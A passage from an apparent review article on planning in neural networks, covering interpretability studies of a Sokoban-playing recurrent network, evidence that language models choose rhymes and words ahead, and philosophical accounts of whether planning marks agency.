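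The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Forcing the network to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also replaced loops with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as it had originally for 30 steps or more, so walking in a loop mostly had the same effect as standing still.

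In another experiment, the researchers trained new networks that could choose to wait. The networks waited more often when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or looping stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most loops are useful delays and only a few are accidents.

Pacing doesn't require the network to represent that it needs more time. A probe could barely detect from the network's activity whether the player was in a loop. Training may have reinforced early delays because the network more often solved levels that began with a delay.

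### Reading a plan from each square

To find out what the network computes during this time, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a DRC of their own. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the player will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either probe can also output "never".

Each probe's input is only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for one square. These probes did much better than probes given the picture of the board instead. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly helped the probes on the picture but made little difference to those on the network. This suggests that the network stores what will happen at a square in the numbers for that square. A probe with so little input could not compute a route across the board, so the network must have done most of that computation.

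When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The routes take shape over several ticks. Some grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they meet, and several can grow at once. Bush and colleagues also give examples of routes that change before the player has acted on them:

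- In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the player's way to another box, and over the next few ticks a longer route replaced it.
- In another, the network at first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could not reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the plan sent the other box elsewhere.
- When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes switched and sometimes kept to the old one.

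The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions happen but not how often. Across 1,000 ordinary levels, the probes' readings predicted the player's later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy during five extra steps before the first move, which supports the general pattern.

The probes also show that the network tends to pace in loops when its plan is poor, and that the plan improves faster while it does so. Taufeeque and colleagues scored the network's plans on hard levels with the F1 measure, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual moves it predicts. Plans scored 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at similar times without a loop. They then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 points otherwise.

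### Making the player take the long way round

To test whether these plans guide the player, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The network normally took the short route.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the player had followed it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

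| Layer edited | Player's route, probe direction | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between directions. This may be because there were only two sensible routes, so disrupting the network's choice of one could be enough to make it take the other. Edits using the probe's directions still worked much better in every layer.

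In the researchers' examples, the probes showed the network filling in the rest of the long route on unedited squares after the edit. This is the most informative result because we would not expect a new route to appear further along if the added arrow had merely triggered the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on difficult levels not designed for the purpose. Editing a box's planned direction changed its next move as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits to the player's planned direction worked much less often, at 7% and 21% on the same two measures.

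The network seemed to resist edits that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor route, the network usually returned to a better one. It may evaluate the inserted plan and reject it. But the edits changed only one square at a time, and activity at other squares still favoured the old plan, so this conflict might also explain the resistance.

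At that stage, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once or gave each a value. The number of extra steps it needed was also only weakly related to how much work a standard search program did on the same level.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that many store future moves directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the player will push a box right from there. The researchers call these path channels and can read a plan from them without training a probe.

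They classified 59 channels as path channels. Some mostly represent moves in the next ten steps, and others represent moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. It stores the later push in a long-term channel until the player has made the earlier one, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced success by 41.3%.

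Editing path channels also controlled the next move better than editing along the probes' directions. Edits to box channels succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the earlier box probe, and edits to player channels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the player probe. The probes had apparently picked up some channels that only correlate with the plan.

The network builds routes with its kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how a square's neighbours affect it. Let R and D be the values in a "box right" and a "box down" channel, with x counting squares to the right and y counting squares down. In idealised form, the update for R is:

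R(x,y) ← R(x,y) + w [R(x−1,y) + R(x+1,y)] + v [D(x,y−1) + D(x+1,y)] − B(x,y)

Two of the terms extend a route forwards. A box pushed right from (x−1,y), or down from (x,y−1), would arrive at (x,y), so a plan to make either push supports a further push from (x,y). The other two extend a route backwards. A box pushed right from (x,y) would arrive at (x+1,y), so a plan to push it onwards from (x+1,y) supports the push from (x,y). The term B stops the route at walls and other barriers. The weight w for going straight is larger than the weight v for turning, so routes tend to turn only when necessary.

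These kernels encode where a box will be after each push, which is part of a transition model. Nobody gave the network this information or trained it to predict the next board.

### One box, two routes

Suppose a box is on A1, the top left square of a three-by-three area, and its target is on C3, the bottom right. Letters stand for columns and numbers for rows. A wall fills the middle square, and there is enough free floor around the area for the player to get behind the box. The box has two equally short routes to the target.

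| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| The network receives the picture | Down at A1, right at B3 | Right at A1, down at C2 |
| The routes grow from both ends | Down at A2, right at A3 | Right at B1, down at C1 |
| The network settles the choice at A1 | Down grows stronger | Right fades |

After the second stage, both routes are complete. The first takes the box down from A1 and A2, then right from A3 and B3. The routes now conflict only at A1, because the box cannot leave that square in two directions at once.

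The short-term path channels settle this conflict because each strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square. With invented weights, and with negative values set to zero, the rule might be:

D ← 1.2 D − 0.5 R

R ← 1.1 R − 0.5 D

If D and R both start at 1, they become 0.70 and 0.60 after one round, 0.54 and 0.31 after two, and 0.49 and 0.07 after three. In the fourth round R reaches zero and D can grow again, so a slight bias towards "down" has settled the choice. In the real network, too, "down" strengthens itself a little more than "right" does, which breaks the tie.

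Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppressed the other within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Once the network has a route for the box, it must also move the player. Because the player has to push from behind, other channels copy the box's route one square back and find a path from the player to the square behind the box. A last group of channels picks out the move at the player's current square and passes it to the output. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the player has just carried out.

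### Dead ends and longer routes

The same kernels let the network abandon a route that fails. In one large level, a route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued straight, turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels carried these values back along the route, weakening it until a different turn at the junction could replace it.

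The researchers then made the negative values at the final wall positive. The network kept the failed route and planned to push the box through the wall. They made similar edits in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edits prevented the weakening 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as settling conflicts between directions.

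This process meets the definition of search in a limited sense. The network generates more than one continuation, eliminates those that run into obstacles and selects among the rest by their strength. But a route's strength is a poor measure of its value, because each step reduces the reward and the path channels do not seem to represent a route's length.

The network usually takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each route lacked its last two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one.

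### What the analysis leaves out

The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, though these seem to matter little. A more important gap is that the path channels and kernels explain how each box gets a route, but not when the network switches between boxes. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking.

Small changes, such as moving the player's starting position by one square, can also alter a plan for no apparent reason. The network can fail at simple coordination. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

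Knowing the mechanism did let the researchers correct another kind of failure. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they could connect. It could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but no wider, however much extra time it had. When the researchers took the weights that maintain and extend its plans and multiplied them by 1.2, it could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. Larger increases could make it unstable and leave it stuck on a wrong route.

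Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and similar extension kernels in four more networks that they trained independently, and most of the networks had the same competition between directions. In the original network, this competition emerged after about 19 million training steps, which was less than 1% of the total and well before the benefit from extra time levelled off.

### What behaviour could not have shown

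An observer without access to the weights would probably conclude that the DRC chooses routes because they are short. In ordinary levels, a network that compared lengths would often behave the same way as one that took the first route to connect. The researchers could distinguish the two only by starting the network with half-built routes.

Benefit from extra time is also an unreliable test for planning, because a network that plans may gain little from it. Bush and colleagues trained a version of the DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move. They could read its plans with probes, and editing those plans changed its route, yet five extra steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels. A version with nine layers and one tick per move gained 5.3%.

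The DRC learned by a model-free method, yet it works out routes before moving, so learning by such a method doesn't rule out planning. This also matters for the debate about birds, because many people would take Lind's model-free account of ravens saving tools as an alternative to planning. Lind's simulated ravens did not plan, but a richer learner with the same kind of reward might.

The DRC's plans are stimulus-decoupled, because they represent pushes that the player has not yet made. By Gärdenfors's standard they are cued, since the board in view triggers them. They have little response breadth, because each basic path channel stands for movement in one direction. Like Othello-GPT, the network has only one task and so does not meet Papineau's criterion.

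### Other networks and other games

A network can plan in this way without a memory that lasts from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues also studied a ResNet, a network without recurrent connections, which passes each picture through 24 blocks of layers and retains nothing for the next picture. Probes for box moves became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the player's moves up to about the sixteenth. The network seems to work out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move. In two of four example levels, it had a complete plan for the boxes by the tenth block.

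Editing these plans changed the ResNet's route most reliably when the edits were made in the first block, although the probes decoded plans more accurately from later blocks. The researchers suggest that an early draft of a plan may be easier to change. They call these results preliminary and have not traced the ResNet's weights the way Taufeeque and colleagues did for the DRC.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet in 2024. It also had a readable plan, but the plan did not improve over time because the network had to recompute it at every step. This ResNet solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC. The DRC's ability to keep and improve a plan is one likely reason for the difference, though the networks also differ in other ways.

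Mini Pacman provides weaker evidence of planning. In this game the player eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after taking a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on it but found little sign that the network represented the player's whole future route, as it had in Sokoban. A probe for the squares the player would enter in the next 16 steps worked better. The predicted path often ended at a pill or an edible ghost, so the network may plan only as far as its next goal. The researchers had not yet edited these representations to test whether they guide the player's moves.

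The walls and targets in Sokoban stay where they are, and each push affects only nearby squares, which suits a network with a board-shaped memory. Foraging has a less regular structure. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues used model-free methods to train recurrent networks in a simulated arena with predators and food patches that run out. The networks, which could observe only part of the arena at a time, developed planning-like behaviour without a separate memory module or a built-in world model. As with the fruit bats, such behaviour could come from comparing possible trips or from remembering which places are currently worth visiting. The methods used on the DRC could help distinguish these explanations, but plans may be harder to read from a network without a board-shaped memory.

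## Tests for planning ahead in language models

Because the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, researchers knew where to look for its plans. Language models have no such layout. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own activations in every layer, which the model can use when it writes later tokens, so a plan for a later word could be anywhere among them. This differs from a plan that the model writes out before answering, which anyone can read.

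### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line fixes the sound that the second must end on but leaves the rest of the second line free. A model could improvise most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write the line towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find improvisation when they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

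Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many each respond to a single recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

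The team then suppressed "rabbit" inside the model at the line break, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending, although it doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more likely by activating features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led to a phrase that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night".

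Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela, so the couplets are even better evidence of look-ahead. They are weaker evidence of search. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiments don't show that the model worked out a line for each and compared the lines.

The representation of "rabbit" is stimulus-decoupled because the word has not yet appeared, although the first line counts as a cue for it by Gärdenfors's standard. The representation also seems to have more response breadth than the DRC's path channels. For example, the "green" feature responds to the word in many kinds of text and led to very different lines in different poems.

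The 70% figure measures how often the model follows an injected plan, so it does not show how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their method may have missed a plan, or the model may not have made one.

### Preparing for the planned word

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights, so they have looked for similar planning in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require evidence of both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. For example, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation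 may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be evidence of forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires a model to plan just beyond the next word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The two smallest always chose "a", which is more common in English. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

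Features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models chose "an" less often where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

A model that writes "an accountant" might have learned the phrase as a single unit, so it would not need to plan ahead to choose "an". To address this, Hanna and Ameisen also test sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1" as a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

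The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the earlier words in the second line did not seem to make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the line's last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original second line as after the changed one.

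Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations h at the end of many first lines with each rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at the same point in a new couplet:

h ← h + 1.5 (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

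One model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as a second line to rhyme with "wing". When the researchers steered it towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, and nearly as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

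The two studies may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. A model that still has the first line in its context can find a rhyme for almost any second line, which would hide how well the second line sets up the rhyme. The test by Maar and colleagues removes that help, so it is probably more sensitive.

### Readable rhymes that the model does not use

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The model has to rhyme with the last word, so steering there may only change how the model represents that word, which it could use later when it needs a rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared something in advance.

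Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish two properties a token position can have. A position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there much better than at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model end the line with that rhyme. They tested for both at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

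In the largest model of each family, probes decoded the rhyme word clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. The difference was also clear in the smaller Gemma models, growing from 11 percentage points in the smallest to 38 in the largest.

For the causal test, the researchers used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the first version but copied in activations from the second. In one successful case, the model continued the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

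| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other ten models, the rate at the line break never exceeded 7%. Only one of the 14 models therefore had a causally active planning site at the line break, although probes could decode the rhyme there in several. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Gemma.

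In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the last word's activations changes the rhyme in early layers but stops working around that layer, where replacing the activations at the line break starts to work. Five attention heads carry most of this information. Changing only what they carried from the last word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

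These rates come from only five pairs of prompts per model. They measure only whether the line ends with the right sound, so the five heads may carry a rhyme sound rather than a chosen word like Haiku's "rabbit". A model without a planning site at the line break may still prepare its rhymes. It could attend to the first line's last word each time it writes a token, which would explain why steering at that word changed the middle of the line in Maar's experiments.

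An effect at one specific position is not enough to show planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes changing rhyme features in Gemma 2 2B and finding a single token where this raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. But that token came immediately before the rhyme word, so the change affected only the next word. A note added in July 2026 reports that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

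*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model than Haiku, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it writes the word. The description alone is weaker evidence than Haiku's changed lines, because the copy that writes it might infer "rabbit" from activations that represent only the carrot and the sound of "grab it".

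### How much of the next paragraph is readable

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could tell from a model's activations at a paragraph break what the next paragraph would contain. They mainly studied Llama 3.2 3B and used two methods. One copies the activations into the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and lets it generate text. The other uses a trained linear map to convert the activations into a list of numbers, which a separate network turns into text. They then scored how similar each method's output was to the paragraph the model had actually written.

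| Basis for reconstructing the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Activations translated by the linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations are therefore about as informative as the next five tokens, and they reveal the subject better than the details. The linear map produced text on at least a related subject 76% of the time, but matched the details moderately well only 3% of the time. Copying the activations matched the subject less often (43%) and the details more often (15%). The team also tried to read an outline of a whole answer from the activations just after the question, and recovered the general subject in about half of cases but little detail.

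Pochinkov and colleagues' definition of planning seems too broad, because it includes any information about future text that they can decode before the model writes that text. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later tokens, although the task requires no planning. Similarly, the subject of the next paragraph may be decodable because the user's question mentioned it. Copying activations into an empty prompt shows that they can guide a paragraph, but in the original text the model can also use everything before the paragraph break and may not depend on those activations.

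Information about the next paragraph also appears late, which suggests that Gemma 2 9B starts preparing a paragraph only when it reaches it. In tests with 20 pairs of topics, text generated from the model's activations just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the next paragraph. The average rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

### Continuations the model does not choose

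A model that searches would have to represent continuations it ends up rejecting. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence of this in path-finding tasks. Before the models answered, their activations contained more information about a correct path they did not choose than about an unrelated decoy. They contained six to eight times as much in short problems but less than twice as much in long ones.

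Sion (2026) found in *Before the Choice* that such results are hard to interpret, because a probe that can identify the option a model will choose may be able to work out the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of puzzles in which the model's choice and the alternatives stayed the same, but a different unchosen alternative led onwards. A probe identified the alternative that led onwards 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacked the information, since the probe may have missed it.

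### How far ahead the plans reach

In ordinary text, language models seem to represent little about specific words far ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in general text, and by eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than predictions from word frequency alone. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes could predict it at the break. In the couplet Haiku wrote, "rabbit" came after six other words, and interventions showed that planning for it influenced those words. How far ahead a model plans therefore depends on what the text requires. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare in the Qwen3 models, though some features helped the models prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

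A plan that reaches many words ahead may still involve little computation, because a model can choose "rabbit" at the start of a line and keep it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) instead measured how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it writes anything. Its puzzles have a central point with several branches of equal length. Suppose one branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. The model receives a list of the connections and the target F, and has to name the first point on the correct branch. It can trace F back to E and then to D, but it has to answer "D" without writing the steps.

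A small transformer trained only on these puzzles learned to solve them with up to three steps of look-ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt and with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. Some models trained on five-step puzzles then solved puzzles of up to eight steps. Each figure is the greatest depth at which a model did detectably better than guessing, so the model may still have failed often at that depth.

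The limit seems to come largely from how the models were trained. Each model saw puzzles of only one depth, and training rewarded only the final answer. In 2025 Abulhair Saparov and colleagues reported that small transformers could solve puzzles of at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Newer models may therefore solve deeper puzzles than GPT-5.4 can. Models that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained to write out the steps solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

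Models that reason in writing do not seem to work out the whole solution before they start writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations as it wrote out its reasoning on 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probes picked up a rough signal of the answer near the start of the reasoning, but they became reliable only near the end.

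## Arguments over whether planning marks the threshold of agency

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes a line, and the Sokoban network works out routes before it moves a box. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether either system is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers explain agency in terms of desires and beliefs. On this view, an agent acts because it wants something and believes the action will bring it about. Many philosophers of action now add intentions, which they consider irreducible to desires and beliefs and crucial to long-term planning.

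Both sides agree that an agent needs more than reflexes but disagree about whether agency begins with planning or long before it.

### An inner world for trying out actions

In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) start from the everyday idea that a subject is intentional if we can predict and explain its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. They then ask what a subject needs for such predictions and explanations to work, and describe several levels of intentionality.

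Pure reflexes, such as an animal's automatic movement towards light, involve no representation and fall below the first level. An animal reaches the first level when it adds information to what its senses deliver. For example, a chicken that sees a dark shape overhead and represents a hawk is adding information, so it can be mistaken. The chicken's representation is cued, but an animal at this level may also have detached representations.

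The next level requires an inner world, a coherent system of all the animal's detached representations. These can include places, food, and actions with their consequences. The idea comes from Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and choose the best. An animal with only cued representations has to solve new problems by trial and error, which can be fatal.

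Brinck and Gärdenfors argue that action requires indexical representations as well as an inner world, because detached representations aren't tied to the here and now. Indexical representations relate things to the subject's own place and time. A patient who knows that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist at noon on 1 April can keep the appointment only if she also knows that she is Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. Similarly, a rat with a map of a maze can't plan a route unless it represents its own position on the map. For full intentionality, Brinck and Gärdenfors also require a representation of oneself that does not depend on the present context.

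This account uses a looser standard of detachment than Gärdenfors's 1995 paper. It counts the rat's map as detached because the rat can represent a distant goal, even if the surrounding maze has just prompted it to do so. By this standard, replay that ends at a distant reward is also detached. Brinck and Gärdenfors saw no need to suppose that a rat could imagine itself elsewhere in the maze. Researchers have since recorded hippocampal activity that at least resembles such imagining, but the recordings have not settled whether rats use it to choose.

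*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. An agent in this sense can represent what would happen if it turned left, even when it turns right. This threshold gives planning a clear role in defining agency, but it is strict enough to exclude many systems that biologists and computer scientists call agents, including any animal that learns which actions lead to reward without representing their outcomes.

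### Accounts on which agents need not plan

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a much less demanding definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents it as four conditions: an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms that regulate its interactions with the environment, and adapt its behaviour in light of those goals or norms.

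None of these conditions explicitly requires representation. A bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical plausibly meets all four, since it has a membrane, moves itself, and does better or worse at staying alive. The definition still excludes a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, because the energy for the movement comes from outside the wall. On this view, planning makes an agent more capable but isn't necessary for agency.

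Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) falls between these positions, arguing that reinforcement learners are agents and supervised learners are not. In supervised learning, a system is trained on examples labelled with the correct output. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is all that the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria require. But a supervised system only learns a better output for each input, whereas a reinforcement learner is sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. For example, the Sokoban network learned to push a box out of a corridor so that it could reach another box, even though the push earned no immediate reward.

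Butlin's minimal agents can learn without a transition model, so they need not plan. But in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search forward with a model of their environment can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. On this view, planning marks a threshold between two kinds of agency.

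Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rejects a single scale and describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states despite disturbances. All living things have some of it, but a pocket calculator has none.
- Autonomy is the ability to start one's own behaviour and, at a higher level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
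- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

Planning and efficacy don't always go together. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, may plan as well as anyone but has little efficacy, while a bacterium has efficacy but doesn't plan. It would be odd to insist that either must have more agency overall.

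Dung counts a learned sensitivity to instrumental value as a minimal degree of planning, so every reinforcement learner plans in this sense, even one that never represents an outcome. Offline planning in the stricter sense falls partly under Dung's dimension of goal-directedness, which at a high level involves choosing actions by the value of their represented outcomes. Saying that scrub-jays or game-playing programs "plan" in Dung's sense is therefore consistent with the finding that a simpler learner could produce their behaviour.

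Dung also disagrees with Butlin about reasons. The brain predicts the results of arm movements using states that a person cannot reflect on or experience, and we would not normally call those predictions the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Its beliefs must be separate from its motivations, combine with different motivations and with one another, and change in response to evidence.

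The arm example is a good objection to counting every use of a predictive model as action for a reason. But reflection seems too much to require. A toddler who drags a stool to a shelf to reach a biscuit acts for a reason, even though she may be unable to think about reasons at all. Dung treats reflection only as part of a sufficient condition and leaves open whether a system could have its own reasons in some less demanding way.

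In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) adds that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at a unified purpose. A system can plan and still do badly at this, as when the Sokoban network once kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. Brinck and Gärdenfors also require an inner world to be unified, but they think this unity comes from how the whole organism works and needs no central controller.

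### Christensen's objections to Sterelny

Sterelny proposed that robust tracking and response breadth together produce belief-like states, and that these states were a step in the evolution of human agency. Christensen objects that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it does not capture belief-like representation, and that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals.

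An imaginary animal shows how the first objection could be right. Suppose it recognises a predator by several independent signs and has ten responses that each depend on the predator's distance and the animal's own condition. Its representation of the predator tracks robustly and has considerable response breadth. Yet the animal may be unable to combine this representation with other information to draw conclusions, or to use it for anything except defence. A person can combine the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet with other information to draw conclusions, and can use it for many purposes.

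Walmsley (2022) restates the second objection as the claim that Sterelny's most complex kind of behavioural control evolved as early as the nervous system. One reason to take this seriously is that even a simple nervous system can combine signals from many sensors and send the result to many muscles. If jellyfish have this kind of control, decoupling can't be a late development that separates a few clever animals from the rest.

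Walmsley replies that Sterelny's account does not need major revision, but concedes that it contains few details about how simple control shades into complex control. Control also often involves continuous coordination, which blurs the boundary between input and output. If real control systems form a continuum, researchers can still set a threshold based on decoupling, but they need a reason to put it at one point rather than another.

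A threshold for agency can withstand both objections if it requires more than Sterelny did. Papineau's criterion helps with the first because a state that combines with different motivations is closer to a belief. Requiring offline planning avoids the second because an animal can have decoupled representations without using them to plan. The simulated jays of Brea and colleagues, for example, had decoupled memories but no planner.

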